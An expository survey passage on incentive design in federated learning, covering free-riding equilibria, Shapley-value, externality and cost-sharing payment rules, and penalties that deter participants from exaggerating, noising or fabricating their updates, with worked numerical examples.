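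Blum and colleagues prove more generally that a stable equilibrium exists if contributions can vary continuously, each participant's own data always help it at or above some minimum rate, and other participants' data help it at a bounded rate. Under these conditions, the least each participant needs to contribute changes continuously with what the others contribute. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one set of contributions in which each participant contributes exactly the least it needs, given the others' contributions.

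### The cost of stability

Even a stable equilibrium can use far more data than necessary. A simple case of Blum and colleagues' construction has one central participant and 100 outer ones, each of which has to gather one unit of information. Each sample a participant collects gives it one unit. A sample from the central participant also gives every outer one 0.1 units, and a sample from an outer participant also gives the central one 0.1 units. The outer participants can't help one another.

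The total number of samples is smallest when the central participant takes ten, which gives all the others exactly what they need. But the central participant needs only one unit for itself, so it cuts back to one sample. The 100 outer participants now get 0.1 units each from it and have to take 0.9 samples each on average, for example by taking one with probability 0.9. Together, those samples give the central participant nine units, so it stops sampling. The outer participants then take one sample each, which makes 100 in total instead of ten. An equal split is envy-free but still takes about 92 samples.

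Blum and colleagues prove that with $k$ participants, the best stable equilibrium and the best envy-free solution can each need more data than the solution that uses the least, by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{k}$. The central participant stops contributing because it has reached its target, not to exploit the others, and it has no reason to contribute more for their benefit unless they compensate it.

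The same pattern holds whenever each sample adds a fixed amount to each participant's information, help is mutual and everyone has the same target. Blum and colleagues show that in the stable equilibrium with the least total data, the participants who contribute collect no more than they need to meet their own targets as a group. Any waste arises because the other participants contribute nothing. In the example, the 100 outer participants can't help one another, so they need at least 100 samples without the central participant's data. If everyone contributes in this equilibrium, it therefore uses no more data than the solution with the least total data. Everyone does contribute when one sample from each of the other participants, added together, would help a participant less than one sample of its own.

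### How much a defector can get away with

Blum and colleagues also tested how close federated averaging comes to a stable equilibrium. Four participants each had 1,600 training images of handwritten characters. Two had mostly difficult images, and two had easier ones. The model started at 55% accuracy, and each participant wanted 70% on its own held-out images. When all four used all their data, federated averaging met every participant's target within ten passes through the data in all 100 runs.

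When one randomly chosen participant then used only a quarter of its images, it still reached its target in 94% of runs. No participant could have reached 70% alone with half of its data or less, so the defector was relying on the others. Its defection cut the total data by only about a fifth, from 6,400 images to 5,200.

Blum and colleagues compared this with MW-FED, which tests the current model on each participant's held-out images and gives a larger share of the next round's work to participants that haven't reached their target. A participant that has reached its target does less, so it produces less surplus for others to use. With MW-FED, a participant that used a quarter of its data reached its target in 45% of runs.

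That is much closer to a stable equilibrium, though a defector would still succeed almost half the time. The experiment also covers only one defector at a time and a single accuracy target. MW-FED introduces a new incentive to lie if participants run the test on their own held-out images and report the result, because one of them can falsely claim to have reached its target early and leave the remaining work to the others.

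## Can payments between participants align their incentives?

Payments from participants who benefit to those who contribute can make it worthwhile to collect data for the whole group. The server usually has no money of its own, so most proposals use budget-balanced payments between participants.

The rules below differ in what they pay for, and the model of Alkarmi and colleagues makes them easy to compare. If participant $j$ contributes $s_j$ units of data, the pooled model is worth

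$$a_i(s) = 1 - \Big(1 + \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, s_j\Big)^{-\beta}$$

to participant $i$. The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how useful $j$'s data are to $i$, and each participant's own data have a weight of 1. The benefit is 0 with no data and approaches 1 as data accumulate, and $\beta$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how fast. Each unit costs its contributor $\gamma_i$.

### The Shapley value

Suppose three participants contribute 1, 2 and 3 units of data, all data are equally useful to everyone, and $\beta = 1$. Each participant gets a model worth $1 - 1/7 = 0.857$, so the total benefit is 2.571. To divide this total according to contribution, suppose the participants hand over their data one after another and each is credited with the resulting increase in the total. The credit depends on the order, because a unit of data adds more when less has already been contributed. A participant's Shapley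 value is its average credit over all possible orders.

| Order | Participant 1 adds | Participant 2 adds | Participant 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.500 | 0.750 | 0.321 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.500 | 0.171 | 0.900 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.250 | 2.000 | 0.321 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.071 | 2.000 | 0.500 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.150 | 0.171 | 2.250 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.071 | 0.250 | 2.250 |
| Average | 0.590 | 0.890 | 1.090 |

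In general, if $A(X)$ is the combined benefit of all $n$ participants when only the members of $X$ have contributed, participant $i$'s Shapley value is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{X \not\ni i} \frac{|X|!\,(n-|X|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[A(X \cup \{i\}) - A(X)\big].$$

*You Get What You Give* (Murhekar, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a payment rule in which each participant receives its Shapley value minus the benefit it already gets from the model. The rule is budget-balanced because the Shapley values always add up to the total benefit. In the example, participant 1 pays 0.267, participant 2 receives 0.033 and participant 3 receives 0.233. Each participant's benefit plus its payment equals its Shapley value, a property called reciprocity.

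### Why the Shapley rule collects too much data

Participants who know the rule will choose their contributions accordingly. Suppose a unit costs each of the three participants 0.04. The table compares their outcomes under various arrangements, including the accuracy-shaping rule of Karimireddy and colleagues, which rewards participants for contributing data by giving them a better model.

| Arrangement | Units in total | Benefit to each | Average utility |
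|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 12 | 0.800 | 0.640 |
| Free sharing, no payments | 4 | 0.800 | 0.747 |
| Highest welfare | 7.66 | 0.885 | 0.782 |
| Shapley rule | 15 | 0.938 | 0.738 |
| Accuracy shaping | 24 | 0.960 | 0.640 |

Under the Shapley rule, each participant contributes 5 units. Equal contributions earn equal shares, so no participant pays another, but the prospect of having to pay keeps contributions up. A participant that contributed nothing would have a Shapley value of zero and would have to pay out its entire benefit.

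Participants collect nearly four times as much data under this rule as under free sharing, yet average utility is slightly lower. This is because the Shapley value also credits participants for what their data would add to smaller groups that never form. When each participant contributes 5 units, a little more data from one of them raises the combined benefit by 0.083 per unit if that participant joins first, 0.025 if it joins second and 0.012 if it joins last. The average is 0.04, which equals the cost per unit, so no participant gains by changing its contribution. But the group has everyone's data, so the extra data are worth only 0.012 per unit, less than a third of their cost.

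Alkarmi and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Under the Shapley rule, no equilibrium in which every participant contributes part of its data maximises welfare, and if participants are alike, they always contribute too much in total. Simulations with three participants, seven cost levels and three values of $\beta$ are consistent with this. The excess was largest when accuracy rose quickly with more data and almost vanished when accuracy barely rose.

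Whether this is a flaw depends on the server's goal. In the example, the participants collect more data under the Shapley rule than they would alone, and each is still better off, which is not the case under accuracy shaping.

### Paying for data at personalised prices

Alkarmi and colleagues adapt a classical solution from the economics of public goods, which they call the externality mechanism. At the contributions that maximise welfare, each participant faces a price for every other participant's data, equal to what one more unit would be worth to it. It pays that price for all the data it uses, its own included, and the others reimburse the cost of what it collected:

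$$p_i = \gamma_i s_i - \beta\, \xi_i^{-\beta-1}(\xi_i - 1), \qquad \xi_i = 1 + \sum_j w_{ij}s_j .$$

In the example, one more unit is worth 0.0133 to each of the three participants, and these prices add up to the unit's cost of 0.04. Each participant pays 0.102 for the 7.66 units it uses and receives 0.102 for the 2.55 units it collected. The payments cancel again, but welfare is now at its highest.

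The server doesn't know how much each participant values data, so it cannot calculate these prices itself. Each participant sends a message that proposes contributions and prices, and the server combines the messages so that no participant can influence its own price. In the classical theory, every Nash equilibrium of this game has the welfare-maximising contributions.

*An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Tang and Wong, 2021) describes a simpler scheme of this type, in which organisations decide how many training rounds to run. Each organisation proposes a number of rounds and names a price, and the server averages the proposed numbers of rounds. With the organisations arranged in a ring, each receives, per round, the price named by the next organisation minus the price named by the one after that. If three organisations name 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04, the first pays 0.02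 per round, the second pays 0.01 and the third receives 0.03. In simulations with ten organisations, the five that valued accuracy more paid the five that valued it less.

The ring's weakness is that an organisation's own price message doesn't affect its payoff, so an organisation acting alone neither gains nor loses by naming a false price. Two neighbours could also collude, with one naming a higher price to increase what the organisation before it receives, at the expense of a third. Tang and Wong guarantee only the weaker form of individual rationality, in which no organisation's payoff falls below zero.

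### Sharing the costs

A more direct way to reach the same welfare is to share the cost of collecting data. Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentives in Federated Learning*, pay each participant a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between its own cost and the others' average cost:

$$p_i = \lambda\Big(c_i(s_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} c_j(s_j)\Big).$$

When three participants have the same cost per unit, the best $\lambda$ is two thirds. If they spend 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, the first receives 0.05 and the other two pay 0.01 and 0.04, so each bears 0.05. A participant that collects another unit bears a third of its cost and gets a third of the benefit, so it gains from collecting more if and only if the group does. In the example, the three collect 7.66 units, the amount with the highest welfare.

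Murhekar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists whenever costs are linear, and that participants reach it by repeatedly adjusting their contributions in the direction that raises their own utility. If everybody contributes at the equilibrium, it maximises every welfare measure in a family that ranges from the average utility to the lowest individual utility.

That condition fails when participants value the same model equally but have different unit costs. The one with the lowest cost then does all the collecting until it runs out of data, as under free sharing, and the theorem no longer applies. This happens in the paper's own example, where two participants share a model worth $8 - 1/(s_1+s_2)$ to each and have unit costs of 5 and 4. Without payments, participant 2 collects 0.5 units and participant 1 collects none, for utilities of 4 and 6. With the rule's recommended $\lambda$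 of 0.44, participant 2 collects 0.67 units and receives 1.19 from participant 1, for utilities of 5.02 and 5.32. Even though the theorem doesn't cover this case, the rule raises the total from 10 to 10.34, which is almost the maximum, and both participants do better than they would alone.

In tests by Murhekar and colleagues, each participant had 100 images at a cost of 0.005 per image. Ten participants trained on handwritten digits and 100 participants on CIFAR-10. In each test, all participants' data came from the same distribution.

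| Method | Welfare, digits | Welfare, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging with all data | 4.91 | 4.58 |
| Participants choose amounts, no payments | 5.34 | 5.68 |
| Participants choose amounts, with payments | 5.46 | 5.89 |

Most of the improvement came from letting participants contribute less than all their data. The payments added 2% for digits and 4% for CIFAR-10.

### When the participants' data differ

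The Shapley rule can leave a participant worse off than training alone if its data are of little use to others. In a variant of the first example, participant 1's data help only itself, while the data of participants 2 and 3 help everyone. At the equilibrium under the Shapley rule, participant 1 gets a model worth 0.932 but has to pay 0.690 for it. After the cost of its own data, its utility is 0.157, compared with 0.640 for training alone, so it would leave.

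With personalised prices, the same participant would collect no data, pay 0.102 for access to the others' data and have a utility of 0.782. The price it pays for every unit equals the small value it gets from the last one, so it keeps the surplus on the earlier units. Under the Shapley rule, most of that surplus goes to the contributors.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the externality rule never leaves a participant worse off than it would be alone, as long as nobody's data harm anybody else and everybody contributes something at the optimum. They first show that, under the rule, a participant's utility depends only on the weighted amount of data it has access to, and rises with that amount. They then show that the optimum gives each participant at least as much data as it would collect by itself, since the benefit to others is a further reason to collect more.

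For the Shapley rule, they prove the same guarantee only when everybody's data are equally useful and equally costly. The argument extends to any participant whose data are at least as useful to each of the others as to itself, so only participants whose data are less useful to somebody else are at risk. (Alkarmi and colleagues attribute one of their simulated failures to a participant that gave others a great deal and received too little for it, but their own proof seems to rule that explanation out.)

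The externality rule gives up reciprocity. Because a participant's utility depends only on the data it uses, the rule covers the costs of a participant with very useful data but gives it no share of the value it creates for others. In one simulation, participant 3's data were three times as useful to participant 2 as participant 2's own. Participant 2 received 139% of its Shapley value and participant 3 only 80%. In another simulation, where one participant's data slightly harmed another's model, participants received between 68% and 338% of their Shapley values. In theory, participant 3 still does better than it would alone, but a hospital with excellent data may reasonably object to a rule that pays it no more than its expenses.

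Alkarmi and colleagues also tested the rules with measured accuracy in place of the formula. Three participants each had 400 images of handwritten digits, spread evenly over the ten digits. At a cost of 0.001 per image, the two rules gave similar accuracy and welfare. At 0.01, a hundred images cost as much as a perfect model is worth, and some participants did better alone than under the Shapley rule. The Shapley rule gave slightly higher accuracy, but the externality rule gave higher welfare. The participants had similar data, so by the theorem nobody should have wanted to leave. But measured accuracy doesn't follow the smooth formula, and contributions under the Shapley rule were still fluctuating, so the guarantee may not hold in real training.

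### When data do harm

Some weights $w_{ij}$ may be negative, for example if two hospitals label the same condition differently. Under the externality rule, a participant that contributes at the optimum is better off than it would be alone exactly when its data help the others on balance. If its data harm them on balance, the welfare-maximising arrangement limits its contribution so much that it has less useful data than it would have alone, and it prefers to leave.

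A participant's payment under the Shapley rule also depends on how the others affect it. Alkarmi and colleagues simulated three compatible participants and a fourth whose effect on them varied. When the three slightly harmed the fourth, the rule compensated it, and it stayed even if it mildly harmed them. When they slightly helped the fourth, the rule charged it, and it stayed only if it provided them a definite benefit.

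A participant whose data are harmful could contribute no data and pay for access to the model instead of leaving. This wouldn't hurt the others and might be worth a lot to that participant, so leaving isn't necessarily the best outcome. The result about harmful data excludes this possibility because it assumes that everyone contributes.

### Adjusting contributions without money

*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* describes IncentFedAvg, a method that uses no payments. In each round, the server sends participants the model and the amount of data each of them currently uses. Each participant trains on a random subset of its data, sized to its current amount, then raises or lowers that amount in proportion to the benefit of one more example minus its cost. If the game has only one equilibrium, the amounts converge to it exponentially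 while the model trains, so the server doesn't need to negotiate them beforehand.

If there are several equilibria, participants add a term for the group's welfare to their adjustment and reduce that term towards zero over time, which steers them to the best equilibrium. But the best equilibrium can still be poor. In the three-participant example, every equilibrium without payments has a total of 4 units, so the method could change how those units are divided but could not reach the 7.66 that would be best for the group. The method also relies on participants including the welfare term, which a strictly selfish participant would leave out.

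### What payment rules need in practice

All the payment rules assume that participants can put a monetary value on accuracy. Tang and Wong give every organisation a revenue per unit of improvement in the model. *Welfare and Fairness Dynamics in Federated Learning* (Travadi, Peng and colleagues, 2023) does the same, and makes each participant's net payoff proportional to its measured contribution. A bank may be able to say how much better fraud detection earns it, but a hospital would find it much harder to put a price on diagnosing a few more patients correctly, and different hospitals might give very different answers.

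The rules also require knowing how accuracy depends on data. In the tests by Murhekar and colleagues, the server estimated this by training models on various amounts of its own data, but a server with enough data to do this has less need of participants. Their rule also requires everybody's costs to be public. Measuring contributions directly takes a lot of computation. Travadi and colleagues note that the Shapley value requires an evaluation for every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each added participant. Measuring only how much worse the model gets when each participant is left out in turn requires one evaluation per participant, plus one for the full group.

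Payments increase the incentive to misreport the amount of data. Under the cost-sharing rule with $\lambda = 2/3$, a participant that falsely claims to have spent another 0.12 receives another 0.08. The server cannot check the claim without an audit.

A participant that reports its total honestly can still profit by splitting its data among fake identities. Qi and Zhu (2024), in *Mechanism for Collaborative Federated Learning*, find that the Shapley value rewards this. In the first example, suppose participant 2 registers twice, with one unit under each name, and the server divides the same 2.571 among four names. The two names together get 1.052, compared with 0.890 if participant 2 had registered once, and the other participants lose the difference. Splitting also slows training, because the server has to combine many small updates instead of a few large ones.

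Paying each participant only what the group would lose without it removes this temptation. Participant 2 would get 0.171 under one name and 0.143 under two. But the three payouts then add up to only 0.564 of the 2.571, so the rule isn't budget balanced and somebody has to hold the remainder. Using multiple names is a more serious problem on open platforms, where anyone can create an account, than among institutions that sign contracts and can verify each other's identities. Qi and Zhu note that Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, allows only one account per participant, but they doubt that such bans are enforceable at scale.

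A participant paid for the amount of data can also still distort the update it computes from that data, so preventing this requires a different kind of penalty.

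## Will participants send truthful updates?

A participant can send an update other than the one it computed, and the server cannot directly check. A participant may do this to pull the pooled model towards its own ideal, or because it competes with the others and profits when their models are worse.

### Exaggerating an update

Chakarov and colleagues show how exaggeration pays with four participants that train a model with a single weight, $x$. Their local losses are

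$$F_1 = x^2, \quad F_2 = (x-1)^2+1, \quad F_3 = 3(x-2)^2+2, \quad F_4 = (x-0.5)^2+3 .$$

If everyone is honest, the four gradients cancel at $x = 1.25$, and the pooled model settles there. Participant 1 would prefer $x = 0$. Suppose it sends $6x$, three times its true gradient, in every round. The server can't distinguish this from the honest gradient of a participant whose loss is $3x^2$. The updates now cancel at $x = 0.9375$.

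| Participant | Its ideal model | Loss if all are honest | Loss if participant 1 triples its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.69 | 5.39 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Average | 1.25 | 2.47 | 2.62 |

Participants 2 and 4 also gain, because their ideal models lie below 1.25 too. Participant 3 loses more than the other three gain together, so the average loss rises.

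Participant 1 would like to move the model even closer to 0. If it multiplies its gradient by $a$, the model settles at $15/(10+2a)$, which approaches 0 as $a$ grows. The only limit is that training must still converge, and with a step size of 0.1 it no longer does once $a$ reaches 35.

Exaggerating gradients helps a participant less in larger groups. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, analyse $N$ participants who jointly estimate the average of their means. If one of them multiplies its gradients by $a$, its own squared error eventually falls to $\left(\frac{N}{N+a-1}\right)^2$ of what it would be with honest gradients. Tripling the gradients cuts the error by almost half in a group of five, but by only 4% in a group of 100.

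Other participants can exaggerate their updates too. If participant 3 also triples its gradient, the model settles at 1.39 and participant 1's loss is 1.94, higher than if both had been honest. Chakarov and colleagues derive the Nash equilibrium for a single round in which each participant multiplies its estimate by a factor of its choice. Their formulas can be applied to ten hospitals with 5 measurements each, where $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ as before, and the average over all hospitals is unknown in advance, with mean zero and variance 1.

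| Behaviour | Error of a hospital that exaggerates | Error of an honest hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All are honest | – | 1.10 |
| One multiplies its estimate by 2.75, its best choice | 0.98 | 1.33 |
| All multiply by 1.54, the Nash equilibrium | 1.69 | – |

A hospital training alone would have an error of 2, so exaggeration destroys about two thirds of the gain from pooling. Every hospital would prefer universal honesty, but none can get there by changing its own behaviour. (Chakarov and colleagues conclude that in very large groups this equilibrium is worse than honesty only if the participants differ enough. That condition comes from a slip in their formula for the honest error. With the slip corrected, the equilibrium is always worse in very large groups whose members differ.)

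### Charging for large updates

Chakarov and colleagues propose to charge participants for sending large updates. If participant $i$ sends the update $m_i$, it pays in each round

$$p_i = C\left(\|m_i\|^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\|m_j\|^2\right),$$

where $\|m_i\|^2$ is the squared length of the update. A participant pays if its update is larger than the others' typically are, and receives money if it is smaller. The payments are budget balanced because whatever a participant is charged for its own update comes off the others' bills in equal shares.

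In the example, the honest gradients at $x = 1.25$ are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. Participant 1 therefore receives $1.33\,C$ per round if it is honest and pays $17.83\,C$ if it triples its gradient. The table adds these payments to the participant's loss, counting only the rounds after the model has settled. $K$ is $C$ times the number of those rounds.

| Participant 1 sends | Its loss | Loss plus payments, $K = 0.07$ | Loss plus payments, $K = 0.3$ |
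|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.25 | 1.92 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 times its gradient | 1.93 | 1.61 | 0.58 |
| Its true gradient | 1.56 | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| Three times its gradient | 0.88 | 2.13 | 6.23 |

With $K = 0.07$, honesty is very nearly participant 1's best strategy. With $K = 0.05$, its best strategy is to multiply its gradient by about 1.4.

The guarantee is therefore of approximate truthfulness. An update is $\varepsilon$-approximately truthful if its typical distance from the true gradient and the amount of noise the participant adds are both at most $\varepsilon$. Chakarov and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, a participant's best strategy is $\varepsilon$-approximately truthful in every round. Being completely honest instead would leave it worse off by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The server can choose any $\varepsilon$, but $C$ must be inversely proportional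 to it.

The last column of the table shows a problem that the theorem leaves out, because it considers only participants who multiply their gradients by a factor of size at least 1. If $C$ is too high, participant 1 does best by shrinking its gradient and collecting money for it. With $K = 0.3$, its best choice is to send about 0.4 times its true gradient, and even sending nothing is better for it than being honest. Chen and Wang make the same restriction for a rule of their own, arguing that a participant who sends too little loses influence over the model. They accept that a malicious participant could collect payments by sending tiny gradients, but the example shows that a merely selfish one may also gain by sending too little.

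### What honest participants pay

A participant with unusual data has to pay even if it is honest. At $x = 1.25$, participant 3 has the largest gradient and pays $17.33\,C$ per round, or 1.21 at $K = 0.07$, on top of a loss of 3.69. It keeps paying after the model has settled, because its gradient there does not shrink to zero. If participant 1 triples its gradient, the model moves further from participant 3's ideal, and participant 3's payment rises to $29.83\,C$. The rule does not guarantee that participant 3 is still better off than with its outside option.

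The rule compares the sizes of updates and ignores their directions, so if two participants have gradients of 3 and −3, neither pays the other, even though their updates would move the model in opposite directions.

The bound that Chakarov and colleagues give for a participant's total payment grows with the square of their measure of heterogeneity. If heterogeneity stays the same as the group grows, the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of participants, because each one has less influence and a smaller $C$ is enough to deter it. Stricter honesty is expensive, since halving $\varepsilon$ doubles $C$ and therefore doubles what an honest outlier pays. (The published bound leaves out this last effect, but it follows from their choice of $C$.)

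### Tests of the payment rule

The theorem requires smooth, bowl-shaped losses, which neural networks don't have, so Chakarov and colleagues also tested the rule in simulations. The tasks were to recognise handwritten characters (the FeMNIST dataset), predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays and classify the sentiment of Twitter posts. They grouped the writers, speakers or users in each dataset into three participants. One multiplied its gradients by a fixed factor throughout training, and the other two were honest.

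Without payments ($C = 0$), the dishonest participant gained by exaggerating on FeMNIST and Shakespeare, but exaggeration barely helped on Twitter. With a large enough $C$, the participant did worse the more it exaggerated. The payment rule also worked when the server used federated averaging, and when it took the median of the updates instead of their average. The median reduced the effect of exaggeration but did not remove the need for payments.

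These tests show that payments can deter a lone cheat in a neural network, where the theory doesn't apply. They don't show how a server would choose $C$ in practice, because the researchers tried several constant values and compared the results, whereas a real server would have to commit to one before training.

Chen and Wang criticise the guarantee because the most a participant could gain by cheating grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. Their own rule keeps the total gain finite however long training lasts. It doesn't need a server, because participants exchange weights directly with their neighbours in a network. After each round, two neighbours compare how abruptly each one's weights have changed course, measured by the squared length of $\theta_{t+1} - 2\theta_t + \theta_{t-1}$. The one with the larger value pays the other in proportion to the difference. Both have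 the numbers, so each can check the payment.

### Competitors who gain from each other's errors

The participants so far have distorted their updates to improve their own models. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study firms that also want their rivals' models to be bad. In their simplest model, $N$ participants all try to estimate the same number, $\mu$. Each has a noisy estimate of its own and sends it to the server, which returns the average. If participant $i$ ends up with the estimate $\theta_i$, its reward is

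$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(\theta_j-\mu)^2 - \lambda_i(\theta_i-\mu)^2 .$$

The first part is the average error of its rivals, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much the participant cares about its own accuracy in comparison.

A participant can add random noise to the estimate it sends, then subtract that noise from the average it gets back. Lying therefore does it no harm, but the other participants get a worse average. They can defend themselves only by giving the average less weight and their own data more.

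Dorner and colleagues prove that no Nash equilibrium exists in which everybody's distortion is finite. As long as the noise is finite, the average contains some information, so each participant gives it at least a little weight. Each of its rivals could then gain by adding more noise. This stops only when the average is worthless and everyone is effectively working alone.

This conclusion depends on participants being able to send absurd numbers without consequences. In an appendix, Dorner and colleagues limit how much noise a participant can add, because participants might be reluctant to send estimates far outside the normal range. Every participant then adds as much noise as the limit allows. The table applies their formulas to ten participants whose own estimates each have an error of 1.

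| Variance of the noise each participant adds | Weight each gives its own data | Error of each participant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.92 |

If competitors add no more noise than their estimates naturally contain, they keep about nine tenths of the benefit of pooling. Collaboration collapses only if they can add far more than that.

### Charging for distance from the average

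Dorner and colleagues' remedy is a penalty of $C(m_i - \bar m)^2$, where $\bar m$ is the average of everything the server received. The server distributes each participant's penalty equally among the others, so the payments are budget balanced. The idea comes from peer prediction methods, which evaluate a report by comparing it with other people's reports when nobody knows the right answer.

The size of $C$ that deters lying follows from a short calculation. Suppose participant $i$ adds noise with variance $v$.

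1. The noise moves the average by $1/N$ of its size, so each rival's error rises by $v/N^2$. This is what participant $i$ gains.
2. Participant $i$'s own distance from the average grows, which raises its expected penalty by $C(N-1)^2v/N^2$.
3. Everyone else's distance from the average grows slightly too. Participant $i$ gets a share of their penalties, worth $Cv/N^2$.

Participants gain nothing by lying if $C$ is larger than $1/((N-1)^2-1)$, which is 0.33 for three participants and 0.0125 for ten. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, and the expected payments are zero because every participant's estimate is equally likely to be far from the average.

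Joining is worthwhile if there are at least three participants, the others are honest and $\lambda_i$ is larger than $N/(N-1)^2$. The threshold is 0.75 with three participants and 0.12 with ten. A firm in a group of ten should join even if it cares eight times as much about its rivals' errors as about its own, because joining a large group improves its own estimate a great deal and helps each rival only a little. With three firms, one that cares mainly about harming its rivals may prefer to stay out.

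Dorner and colleagues extend the penalty to training a model over many rounds. They prove that the noise a participant wants to add shrinks in proportion to $1/C$, whatever the other participants do. The result covers only noise that averages to zero, in amounts that participants fix before training begins.

Experiments tested this on FeMNIST and Twitter posts. In each of 10,650 rounds, the server picked three people's data to compute updates. A third of the people added noise to their updates, and the rest were honest. The experiments counted any increase in the final model's loss as a gain for those who added noise, so these people behaved like participants who cared only about doing harm.

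| | FeMNIST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if everyone is honest | 86% | 68% |
| Rise in loss caused by noise | 0.042 (noise level 9) | 0.079 (noise level 5) |
| Largest $C$ tested | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Total payment that 90% of honest participants stayed below at this $C$ | 0.006 | 0.034 |

On FeMNIST, a $C$ of 0.00005 was enough to make adding noise unprofitable. Even at four times that value, 90% of honest participants paid less than a seventh of the damage that the noise would have done. On Twitter, the corresponding limit was nearly half of the damage. Replacing the average with the median didn't remove the need for payments, because cheats could do just as much damage by adding more noise.

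Dorner and colleagues assume that all participants draw their data from the same overall population and that nobody knows whether its own data are unusual. They warn that, in reality, a participant that expects to be far from the average also expects to pay, and may not join. Its data could be the most valuable to a model meant to work for everybody. They recommend keeping $C$ as low as possible and using the method only between firms.

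### Penalties without money

If participants can't value accuracy in money, the server can penalise a participant by returning a less accurate result instead of charging it money. In Dorner and colleagues' version, each participant receives the average plus random noise, and the noise is larger the further its own report was from the average.

According to the original theorem, this also makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem omitted a necessary assumption. A participant that ignores the server's answer and relies entirely on its own data can't be hurt by a noisy answer, so it can send wildly wrong reports without harming itself. Dorner and colleagues discovered the gap when they used a language model to try to formalise the paper in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The corrected theorem applies only if participants keep the weight they give their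 own data below a certain limit.

Raising $C$ can bring this limit arbitrarily close to 100%, which Dorner and colleagues offer as reassurance. However, it also adds more noise to what honest participants receive, because even honest reports differ from the average by chance. Suppose there are ten participants with $\lambda = 1$ whose own estimates have an error of 1. With $C = 0.1$, the limit is 67% and an honest participant's error is 0.18, compared with 0.10 if the server added no noise. With $C = 1$, the limit is 92% and the error is 0.55, so protecting against participants who nearly ignore the group removes half the benefit that honest participants would get from collaborating.

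Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, use noise in a similar way against participants who invent data. Their participants want to estimate the same quantities and do not compete, but they pay different amounts to collect a sample. In one example, each sample has a variance of 100, and three participants pay 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per sample. A participant's total cost is its squared error plus what it spends on samples. Working alone, the three would have total costs of 3.63, 5.14 and 6.32.

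The group's cost is lowest when participant 1 collects all the data, but participant 1's cost would then be 4.20, so it would leave. If no participant may end up worse off than it would be alone, the best arrangement is for participant 1 to collect about 71 samples and participant 2 about 7. Participant 2's cost is then 1.72.

Participant 2 can do better by sending seven made-up numbers and then subtracting them from the average it gets back. This gives it the benefit of participant 1's 71 samples without collecting any itself, for a loss of 1.40. The others can't subtract the invented numbers, so their estimates get worse. Counting the samples wouldn't catch this.

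Clinton and colleagues propose a mechanism that compares each participant's average with the average of a random selection of the others' data. It then adds noise to the remaining data before using them in that participant's estimate, and the noise increases with the difference. An invented average will usually differ by more than an honest one, which differs only by chance. Some participants for whom collecting data is expensive have to collect more than would be efficient, so that the server has enough independent data for the comparison.

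Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium under this mechanism, and no participant does worse than it would alone. The efficiency guarantee is weak, since under favourable conditions it limits the group's total cost to at most eight times the best achievable. If samples cost everyone the same, honest pooling among $N$ participants divides each one's cost by $\sqrt{N}$, so the bound guarantees a gain over working alone only when there are more than 64 participants. The actual cost may be much lower than the bound.

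### Comparing reports with each other

Clinton and colleagues' comparison of averages works for bell-shaped data, but a participant could invent numbers that have the right average and are otherwise wrong. A second paper from the same research group, Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, compares whole distributions instead. For each participant, the server does the following:

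1. It picks one data point at random from the others' submissions.
2. It calculates what share of the others' remaining data lies below that point.
3. It uses the participant's submission to make the best possible prediction of that share.
4. It scores the participant by the squared error of the prediction, and a lower score earns a better reward.

Because the server makes the best use of whatever the participant sends, altering the data can only make the prediction worse on average, while sending more genuine data improves it. For images and text, the server turns each item into numbers and applies the test to each number. In experiments, participants who padded their datasets with material from image generators or language models scored worse than honest ones.

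The exact guarantee requires the server to know in advance how likely various distributions are. A simpler version drops this requirement, but honesty is then only approximately optimal. Both versions require data rather than updates. They also assume that everyone's data come from one distribution, so a hospital with unusual patients would get a poor score for telling the truth.

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, apply peer prediction to the updates. Each participant reports whether each weight in the model should go up or down. The server pairs participants and pays them for agreeing about the same weight, minus what they would earn for agreeing about unrelated weights.

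Suppose each participant's training gives the right direction for 80% of the weights, and up and down are equally common. Two honest participants agree about the same weight 68% of the time and about unrelated weights 50% of the time, so their score is the difference, 0.18. A participant that skips the training and always reports "up" scores zero. One that reports the opposite of every result scores −0.18 when paired with an honest participant.

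This method uses only the direction of each change, so it wouldn't detect a participant that triples its gradient. It also needs every participant's directions to be right more often than chance. Witt and colleagues found that this held for images of digits and for news articles, even when participants had very different mixtures of categories. Those participants still agreed about what each digit or article was. An honest participant whose data called for the opposite change in most weights would score like one that cheated.

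### When several participants misreport together

Under nearly all these guarantees, honesty is best for a participant if the others are honest. Groups of dishonest participants are harder to deter because the server judges each report by comparing it with the rest.

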